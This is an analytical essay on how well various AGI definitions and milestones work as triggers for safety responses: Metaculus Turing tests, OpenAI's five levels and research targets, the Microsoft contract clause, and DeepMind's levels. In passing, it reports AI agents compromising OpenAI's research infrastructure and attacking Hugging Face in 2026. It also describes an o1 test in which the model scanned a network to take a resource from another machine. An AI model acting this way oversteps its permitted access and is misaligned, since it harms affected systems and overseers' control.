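Matthew Barnett, who has written several Metaculus questions about AI, proposed replacing an earlier definition of AGI with one he considered clearer. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) drops the car, the exam and the programming exercises, and sets detailed rules for the conversation. The test must last at least two consecutive hours. All the judges and human competitors must have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails, and must be trying to make the AI lose.

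Barnett also fixed a pass mark, which the strong question lacks, and it is rather forgiving even though the judges are much tougher. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. Suppose five humans and one AI take part, and each judge names the participant they think is the AI. The AI passes if at least half the judges name a human. Judges guessing at random would name the AI one time in six, so the AI would still pass if judges caught it 45% of the time, which is far better than chance.

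Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, also defined AGI's arrival as the point when a system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Someone may stage a similar test to settle a long-standing bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that a computer will pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked forecasters about that bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

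Barnett's version is the best of these definitions for finding out whether AI can imitate a person. An expert could also use the two hours to test learning and reasoning, which partly answers the complaint about rigid models. As a warning of danger, it has the same flaw as the weak question's Turing test, because a dangerous AI could fail it over some harmless quirk. An AI could also pass without posing a serious threat, because it has no dangerous aims or lacks the means to pursue them.

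### The strong question as a trigger

Some of the strong question's wording is loose, despite its numbers and named car kit. For both the conversation and the car, Metaculus can accept something "sufficiently similar", and the car has only to be assembled "satisfactorily". The text has also changed over time. The question opened in 2020 but names a "circa-2021" kit, and it no longer requires a minimum score in every exam subject. Forecasters can update their predictions when the text changes, but if an organisation had promised to act "when the strong question resolves", someone else's edits would change the conditions of that promise.

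The milestone also comes too late for most purposes. In October 2026, when JARVIS showed robots struggling with long LEGO builds, AI was already speeding up the development of its own successors. The danger from automated AI research may come before the milestone, in which case even an immediate response to the milestone would be too late.

The question is also only loosely linked to risk, though a two-hour conversation is more relevant than anything in the weak question. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well a model could manipulate people over a long period. The programming criterion is also somewhat relevant, because AI that writes good code can help build better AI. A planner who had tracked only that criterion since 2021 would have had an earlier and more useful warning than the full question could give.

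The strong question has better instructions for judges than the weak one and a far harder physical task, which mostly makes the question resolve later. The two abilities that 80,000 Hours found missing, long independent work and new scientific insight, would be more useful to a planner than either.

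## OpenAI's five levels and its research automation targets

On 9 July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed staff a scale with separate levels for long independent work and new insight, the two abilities missing from the strong question. A company spokesperson gave reporters the details, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* appeared two days after the meeting. Senior leaders had drawn up the scale, but they considered it a work in progress and might change it after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

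Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives the short wording from OpenAI's own document. Bloomberg describes some of the levels more fully.

| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | can hold a conversation with people |
| 2. Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
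| 3. Agents | systems that can take actions | can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

The leaders told staff that OpenAI was on level 1 and close to level 2.

OpenAI's scale has no level labelled AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at level 5, level 4 or an unlisted level 6. The Decoder matched level 5 to the definition in OpenAI's charter, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but OpenAI had not made that link in its document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't choose a level either. He said in January 2025 that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model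 Passes AGI Threshold* reports.

Altman saw this as a reason to have levels. In November 2024, he said the yes-or-no question had become "too coarse as we get closer" (quoted in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human-level AI is not a super*, 2025). Planners have a similar reason to like levels, since each one could trigger a different response, but that works only if people can tell when AI has reached each level.

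### Where the AI of late 2026 would stand

Nobody disputes that OpenAI reached level 1. The only verdict on level 2 came from Altman. In September 2024 he said that o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem before answering, was taking the company to the beginning of level 2, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). In October, talking about the same model, he said that OpenAI had "clearly got to level two".

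*OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), a video that includes the October remark, broadly agrees with him. It argues that it had become easier to find a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. Yet o1 scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a set of programming problems taken from real scientific research. Whether that score counts against level 2 depends on what "basic" problem-solving includes. This hardly matters for late-2026 models, which have solved open research problems in mathematics.

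Level 3 is less clear, because "several days" could describe the time that passes or the amount of work done. An agent that checks a mailbox once an hour for a week has acted for several days but done little work. It is also unclear how much help the user may give. OpenAI's researchers give their agents many tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful ones. A strict reader would say that an agent which needs correcting within a day's work can't be trusted with several days of it, while a lenient reader would reply that many employees also need correcting that often.

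The widest disagreement is over level 4, starting with its wording. The chart describes AI that can "aid in invention", while in Bloomberg's version the AI comes up with the innovations itself. Axios's September 2024 report has the weakest wording, describing AI that can help discover new information, which a good search engine can do.

The chart defines level 4 as AI that can aid in invention, and by that standard OpenAI arguably reached it in autumn 2024, the same autumn it reached level 2. The video from October 2024 describes a mathematics professor who gave a problem to o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. After 43 seconds the model produced a new and correct proof, which he found more elegant than the human one.

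A reader who follows Bloomberg's wording would want the AI to come up with the idea. The mathematical results of 2026 come close to this, since AI supplied arguments human experts had failed to find. But a proof answers a question somebody else asked, and much of an inventor's skill lies in noticing what is worth inventing. At OpenAI, people still decide which research ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. So this reader could accept every one of the proofs and still deny that AI is an innovator in AI research. The two readers agree about what AI has done, so a more impressive proof would not settle their disagreement.

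The first reader is right according to the chart's wording, which is OpenAI's own. But that reader's interpretation is less useful for a planner, because it makes level 4 so easy to reach.

Whether AI has reached Level 5 depends on which organisation is meant. AI could plausibly do most of the work of a two-person translation agency already, but OpenAI reports that people there still set priorities and decide whether to release a model.

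The forum post *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects to the order of the levels. Many people are competent agents but can't solve problems like someone with a doctorate, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should come before agency. The events of 2026 support the objection, though they suggest that levels 3 and 4 are the ones reversed. AI was producing proofs that arguably belong on level 4 while it still needed help with a day's work, which arguably put it short of level 3, so a company could honestly have reported almost any level from 2 to 4.

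OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting levels. Altman was still citing the scale in January 2025, but it does not appear in the company's main statements of its plans in June and September 2026, and OpenAI seems never to have announced reaching level 3 or 4. A safety organisation that had promised to act "when OpenAI announces level 4" would be waiting for an announcement based on a scale the company no longer appears to use.

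### The intern and the researcher

At the October 2024 event, Altman also mentioned a milestone not on the scale, AI that is materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI. He thought it would feel like an important discontinuity but that progress would probably be smooth even then.

In an October 2025 livestream, a year later, he set dates for something similar. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He also warned that the company might fail completely. Asked when AGI would happen, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 target instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

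On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its first target, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) emphasizes the qualifiers that the tasks are well-defined, a human directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months.

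OpenAI published some of the data behind the announcement:

- By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' working time.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.
- Each person who runs experiments was running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company also had far more computing power.
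- So few people were coming to one team's help sessions for troubleshooting experiments that it stopped holding them.

The 3.1 figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much research they produced, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that the humans work. An agent-workday is eight hours, so a single agent running around the clock logs three of them every day. The figure is therefore equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock, a possibility that Tunguz (2026) raises in his title, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* Agents also spend a growing share of their effort monitoring training runs, where an hour of running time may contain little work. OpenAI expects overall progress to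 speed up less than these measures rise, because the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck.

The figures on success and human help are more relevant to the definition. OpenAI found that agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged success, and only tasks with a clear outcome counted, which probably favours the kind of work that agents do well. Humans stepped in during most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That finding covers six months, so it partly reflects earlier, weaker models, but it concerns tasks of at most one working day, while the intern is supposed to manage some that take a few days. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. These findings are consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, but they mean that the "intern" needs a fairly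 attentive supervisor.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 has become vaguer since Altman announced it. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the original description, a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" together with OpenAI's researchers. In September, OpenAI described an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

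These are quite different milestones. If the measure is hours of work, OpenAI may already have met the June version, since agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, or about three quarters of the total. It was still far from meeting the original description, because agents did almost none of the high-level planning. OpenAI could therefore announce success in 2028, or well before, without having built what Altman promised in 2025.

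### Who declares a target met

OpenAI chose the intern target, defined it, collected the data and announced the result, as Gear Live notes. It had an obvious interest in the result. Altman had publicly named the target month, and OpenAI soon reused the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a post about how much more AI work has become worth paying for.

The main problem is probably the definition's vagueness rather than deliberate exaggeration, though. OpenAI listed many of the weaknesses in its own data and admitted in the same post that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself and remains under control. A company interested only in selling its products would have left that out. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how much direction is too much, or who chooses the tasks, so an equally honest company could have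 made the announcement several months earlier or later. An agent that finishes three-day tasks 30% of the time "can carry out" such tasks in one sense, and so can one that finishes 90% of them.

An outside examiner could have helped, and Anthropic let METR examine its own speed-up the following month. But even an examiner with full access would have had to invent a standard for deciding whether OpenAI's system qualified as an intern.

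OpenAI currently benefits from announcing that it has reached a milestone. If reaching one obliged it to pause, or led a government to step in, the company could instead have a reason to delay the announcement, and the same loose wording would make that easy.

A milestone that only the developer can confirm won't do much to persuade governments, but a safety organisation that is only reassigning its own staff can rely on OpenAI's statement that it has built an automated research intern.

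### How much warning they give

The intern announcement came too late to trigger work on monitoring AI agents. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. After the Hugging Face incident, it also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. The announcement came 48 days after the shutdown, so an organisation that waited for it would have missed the events that showed why monitoring was needed, even if it could respond overnight.

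Level 2, though vague, would have been a better trigger. Altman said in September 2024 that reaching it would make level 3 possible "relatively quickly". An organisation that believed him and started preparing for agents that October would have had 21 months before the shutdown, more than enough for the ten-month response in the earlier example. This is partly hindsight, since in 2024 many people had good reason to discount such remarks as marketing. Still, an early milestone can be more useful than a later one that is clearer, provided that the response takes few enough resources to risk on a false alarm.

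The intern is more useful as an early warning of the automated researcher, which OpenAI forecasts for March 2028, about eighteen months after the announcement. A ten-month response that began at once would be ready in July 2027, with eight months to spare. That margin depends on OpenAI's forecast, and a company whose research is speeding up could well finish early. An organisation that waited for the automated researcher itself would have no time to prepare if the danger comes from what such a system does next. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects AI systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development" and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences.

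### A goal and a danger sign

The research targets are more closely tied to risk than the two Metaculus questions. The intern falls well short of Karnofsky's tripwire for automated AI research, but an automated researcher that could deliver large projects alone would come close. Pachocki also notes that AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them. A research milestone could be met before a robot can build a model car, which is one of the Metaculus requirements.

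The five levels have a looser connection to danger. Level 3 matters because agents that act for days are harder to supervise than chatbots, and a system that can aid in invention might help to invent a weapon. But the scale measures how much useful work AI can do, and as Axios noted in 2024, it omits AI that acts on its own initiative.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, was better suited than the five levels to deciding when to change safety strategy. It rates models by specific dangers, and OpenAI describes it as a guide for spotting new capabilities and planning what to do about them. "Level 2" meant only that o1 was good at solving problems. Under the framework, Axios reported, o1 was rated medium risk for persuasion and for weapons. The weapons rating reflected its ability to help people who already knew something about making them. OpenAI also described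 a test in which o1's target had stopped running, so the model scanned the network and got what it needed from another machine. In 2024, that test was a more useful indication of what would happen in the summer of 2026 than anything on the five-level scale.

The framework also covers AI that improves itself. The October 2024 video pointed out that the version then in force treated fully autonomous AI research as a "critical" danger, and that OpenAI had promised not to train models at that level. Yet Altman had just called something very similar a good milestone, and a year later it was a company goal with a date. A critical rating no longer rules out release, since OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra with one for cybersecurity. OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if it finds a risk unacceptable, but it has not committed to any specific change if it reaches the March 2028 target.

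OpenAI acted on a trigger in August 2026. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments without waiting for proof. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. The trigger contained one model, as intended, but a rule meant to slow AI research as a whole would also need to cover the computing power that such a restriction frees up.

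## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had financial terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Some or all of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once it did. Few definitions of AGI have had agreed consequences, so the contract's definition is a useful test of what happens when the people applying a definition stand to gain or lose from the result.

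The definition came from OpenAI's charter, an April 2018 statement of principles that describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Suppose desk workers make up 40% of a country's workforce and earn 60% of its wages. An AI that outperforms all of them but can do no other work meets the definition if the measure is wages, but not if it is jobs. The definition also leaves open whether AI must beat the average worker or the best one, and whether doing the same work more cheaply counts as outperforming. AI may also change which work is economically valuable by lowering the price of the work it can do.

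### OpenAI's board as the judge

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract became public years later as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract repeats the charter's definition almost word for word. The contract therefore defines AGI no more precisely than the charter, which is a statement of ideals.

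OpenAI's board decided whether the contract's definition of AGI had been met. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's description of its own structure: "the board determines when we've attained AGI". Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point, so if the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable systems.

There was a public-spirited case for this, since OpenAI's charter puts the company's duty to humanity first, and a board that takes this duty seriously might not want an investor to control AGI. But by declaring AGI, the board would also have freed its own company from an expensive obligation. TechRadar calls the original clause a rather vague trigger that OpenAI alone could pull.

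### A definition in dollars

The companies later seem to have added a financial condition. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to wording much like the charter's. The companies' announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026 don't give the figure.

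A profit condition protects Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI early, because OpenAI could hardly do so while it was losing money on everything it sold. It also means the parties would argue about financial accounts instead of intelligence, and they have more practice settling that kind of dispute.

The $100 billion threshold still left room for dispute, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it made $10 billion a year from 2029 on, its total profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2038. But years earlier, OpenAI could have used a sales forecast to argue that its systems were already able to generate that much, and Microsoft could have disputed the forecast.

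This is the worst version of the definition for a safety planner, because a company could earn $100 billion from a popular and fairly harmless product, or build a dangerous system that it never sells. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in the summer of 2026, when the company did not expect to make a profit for years.

### The expert panel

OpenAI lost its power to decide alone in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. The new agreement also split up the consequences:

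- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its Azure cloud service's exclusive access to OpenAI's programming interface, would last "until Artificial General Intelligence".

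This fixed the most obvious flaw, that OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by announcing it had reached AGI. Microsoft also had less to lose from such an announcement, because it would keep its rights to the models. It owned about 27% of OpenAI's restructured business too, so it could expect to profit from AGI either way.

The announcement left out most of what the panel would need to work. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* welcomes outside experts but asks who would choose them, and TechRadar asks how they would decide. OpenAI gave the panel no definition of AGI to apply, no list of evidence it could demand and no deadline. The announcement also left unclear whether exclusivity would end when OpenAI declared AGI or when the panel agreed, which could be months apart. The full contract may have settled some of this, but outsiders could not check.

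One part of the agreement did use a measurable quantity. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing power thresholds. The companies set these well above what leading models of the time needed. Computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but different people working from the same records would calculate the same figure.

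Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the debate over AGI would almost inevitably become a contractual dispute, given the opaque terms and the money involved. As late as 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, again without publishing the definition.

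### Dates replace AGI

Two months later, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Their summaries of it did not use the term AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

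The amendment replaced terms that depended on AGI with terms that depend on calendar dates. This removed both the need for a panel and the risk of a dispute over whether AGI had been reached.

After seven years, two rich companies with good lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition of AGI chose to do without one. This doesn't show that no definition could have worked, because they were renegotiating several things at once, and OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider.

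That history partly supports the claim in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The $100 billion condition fits that description. The charter's definition fits it less well, since OpenAI wrote it more than a year before the Microsoft deal. It seems to have started as a sincere attempt to describe a goal, and the companies used it differently once money was involved.

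### Who has claimed that AGI is here

Several people in the industry have since claimed, or come close to claiming, that AGI has arrived. Daniela Amodei was among the more cautious, saying that some commercial models may already be a kind of AGI. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian, reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

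Brockman went further at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September. He said of AGI, "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

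Some coverage treated this claim by OpenAI's president, Brockman, as the company's own, but OpenAI has not formally claimed AGI for Astra. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI says the model likely marks the onset of AGI. That reading is understandable because Brockman was speaking at a company briefing, but OpenAI did not put the claim in writing at the launch. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, "AGI" appears only in the name of a test, ARC-AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, also distinguishes Brockman's personal opinion from the company's position.

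Readers would have had trouble knowing which definition to use to check Brockman's claim, because three articles published on the same day gave different ones. Franzen quoted the charter. Constantin reported that OpenAI defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that does appear in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalled a definition that covered all economically valuable work, which is much stricter than the charter's "most".

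The published results don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. The launch page lists scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks, with no human result for comparison on either. Settling this would require comparing AI with workers across a large part of the economy, including physical jobs.

The scholars Hanna and Bender deny that "AGI" refers to any particular technology on the way. In 2023, by contrast, a team of Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Microsoft's own employees had thus reported early signs of the event that would have ended its licence. OpenAI's board did not declare that AGI had been reached.

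### What the claims set off

None of these claims triggered an agreed consequence. The clause had been gone for four months by the time Brockman spoke. Even under the panel arrangement, his remark would have had no effect unless OpenAI made a formal declaration and the experts agreed. He might also have spoken more carefully if a share of the company's revenue had depended on what he said.

The charter contains another trigger that directly concerns safety. OpenAI worried that a race to AGI would leave no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. As an example, OpenAI suggested doing this once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years. One unusual strength of this trigger is that it would apply before AGI arrived, leaving time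 to act. But OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances of success, and it said only that it would work out the details case by case.

If Astra is AGI, OpenAI should arguably have considered keeping this promise. Astra's launch page lists it at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra did better on many other tests, and OpenAI could deny that Anthropic was ahead or had the right values. The charter doesn't require OpenAI to explain its decision, and the two companies kept competing. The promise may not matter much any more. *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that Altman's new principles of April 2026 omit it and mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

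Astra did meet a narrower milestone that had consequences, a "critical" rating for cybersecurity. This meant it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. According to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was again judging its own model, but it had a specific danger to test for and a response suited to that danger.

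### The case for a panel

An expert panel is still better than a declaration by one party, even if the panel's standard is vague. Under the 2019 arrangement, Microsoft would have had to trust OpenAI's board, whose company stood to gain from declaring AGI. Courts routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable", and people mostly accept the rulings because the judge doesn't profit from them. Experts with access to a company's evidence could also explain their verdict, which would make the next one easier to predict.

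But the October 2025 panel could only review a declaration by OpenAI, so it could block a premature one but could do nothing if OpenAI made none. That worked for the contract because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI. If declaring AGI meant having to pause, a company would rather stay silent, and the same panel might never meet. The experts who settle disputes over Metaculus' weak question must also wait for a claim.

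A panel for safety purposes would therefore need the power to start its own reviews, and regular access to systems that a company uses only internally. Neither the company nor its critics should choose all the members. The panel would also need a deadline, because every month of deliberation adds to the recognition delay. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests asking the experts whether they can still rule out the danger, rather than whether they can prove it has arrived. They could probably answer that question within weeks for a model's ability to break into computer networks, but it is hard to see how they could do so for its ability to do most economically valuable work.

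## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

A panel judging whether AGI has arrived needs a more exact definition than "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published a candidate in November 2023. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale whose steps are percentiles of human performance. Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term AGI, co-wrote the paper.

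They compared nine well-known definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It doesn't have to think like a brain.
- Measure generality (how many kinds of task it can do) as well as performance (how well it does them).
- Require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work.
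- Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if nobody uses it for that job.
- Test realistic tasks that people actually value.
- Describe the whole path to AGI, not just an endpoint.

These principles avoid some problems with other definitions. Because they exclude physical work and require only potential, not deployment, an AI system could count as AGI before it can assemble a model car or has earned $100 billion.

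### The grid

The performance levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, the comparison group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s program that moved simulated blocks |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
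| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A narrow system reaches the level on one task or a small set, while a general one must reach it on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at a few tasks, as long as it matches or beats the median skilled adult at most others. The paper calls the general version of level 5 artificial superintelligence (ASI).

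In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. The chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple code, but not at mathematics or getting facts right.

### The autonomy scale

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of the grid and put it on a separate scale, which describes how people and AI divide the work. For each step on that scale, they suggested which systems would probably make that division workable and some of the risks it would introduce.

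| Autonomy level | Division of work | Systems likely to make it workable | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | a human does everything | none | none |
| 1. Tool | a human controls the task and AI does routine parts | Competent narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a human asks | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
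| 3. Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | one-sided attachments to AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a human guides it or does parts | Expert AGI | mass job losses, widespread listlessness |
| 5. Agent | AI works on its own | Virtuoso AGI, ASI | misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment here means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. A more capable system makes more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them. For example, someone with a fully self-driving car might turn off the self-driving to teach a teenager to drive.

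The paper also briefly links performance to risk. Below the Expert level, harm comes mostly from what people do with AI. An Expert AGI would make fewer simple mistakes but displace many more workers. Extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, because an AI that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them. Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of each level's risks, which a planner would need before tying a response to any level.

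### Rating one model

Suppose an examiner wants to rate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in December 2026, using four tasks. Nobody seems to have compared the model with representative samples of skilled adults on any of them, so these ratings are rough guesses:

- **Coding: Expert.** Astra's "critical" rating for cybersecurity implies hacking skills that most working programmers lack. It is less clear how it would handle a large project that takes months.
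- **Mathematics: Virtuoso.** In ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis and several other major results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). This is only indirect evidence about Astra. People also still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, so Superhuman would be too generous for mathematics as a whole.
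- **Long video games: Competent.** Plenty of players never finish Portal, as Astra did. A regular player needs far less than Astra's 24 hours, though, so an examiner who cared about speed would choose Emerging.
- **Learning on the job: Emerging.** Many current systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare the result to amnesia. An agent can keep notes, but six months in a job teach a person a lot that never gets into notes.

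Astra's general level is the highest one it reaches on "most" of these tasks. If "most" means at least 90%, Astra has to reach a level on all four, so it is an Emerging AGI, like ChatGPT in 2023. If "most" means more than half, three tasks are enough, and Astra is a Competent AGI. An examiner who accepted exactly half would call it an Expert AGI.

The paper doesn't settle which reading is right. A footnote suggests that the required share will be "very high" but probably not 100%. Under the main text, a system qualifies if it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark (a standard set of tests), but an examiner can rule it out by finding "several" tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that passed 990 of 1,000 benchmark tasks would meet the first two criteria, but an examiner could still rule it out under the third.

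Choosing between two plausible task lists can change the same model's rating just as much. Suppose the examiner keeps "more than half" but splits coding into websites, databases, testing, debugging and security. If Astra is Expert at all five, it reaches that level on six of eight tasks and becomes an Expert AGI. If the examiner instead leaves coding whole and splits learning on the job into four tasks, Astra is Competent or better on only three of seven and drops to Emerging.

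The choice of comparison group can also change the result. Most adults can't program at all, so compared with adults in general, Astra's coding would be Virtuoso. Its game-playing might be Expert, since many adults have never played anything like Portal. Astra would then be an Expert AGI on the original four tasks, though its learning would still rank lowest.

Morris and colleagues also left open whether the humans a model is compared with may use AI. Programmers in 2026 typically do, and one who uses Astra should usually do at least as well as Astra alone. If the comparison allows AI, Astra would therefore fall below the median at coding, and at mathematics for the same reason. Its general level would then be Emerging again.

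In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the DeepMind grid treats a system as either narrow or general. Grades would be more informative than a single cut-off because they would show a system's progress from, for example, 20% of tasks to 45%, but they would not help the examiner choose the tasks.

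### The benchmark that Morris and colleagues left to others

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark because they thought developing one was too complex for one team and wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to take part. They described a good benchmark as a broad set of tasks, some open-ended, to which testers would keep adding.

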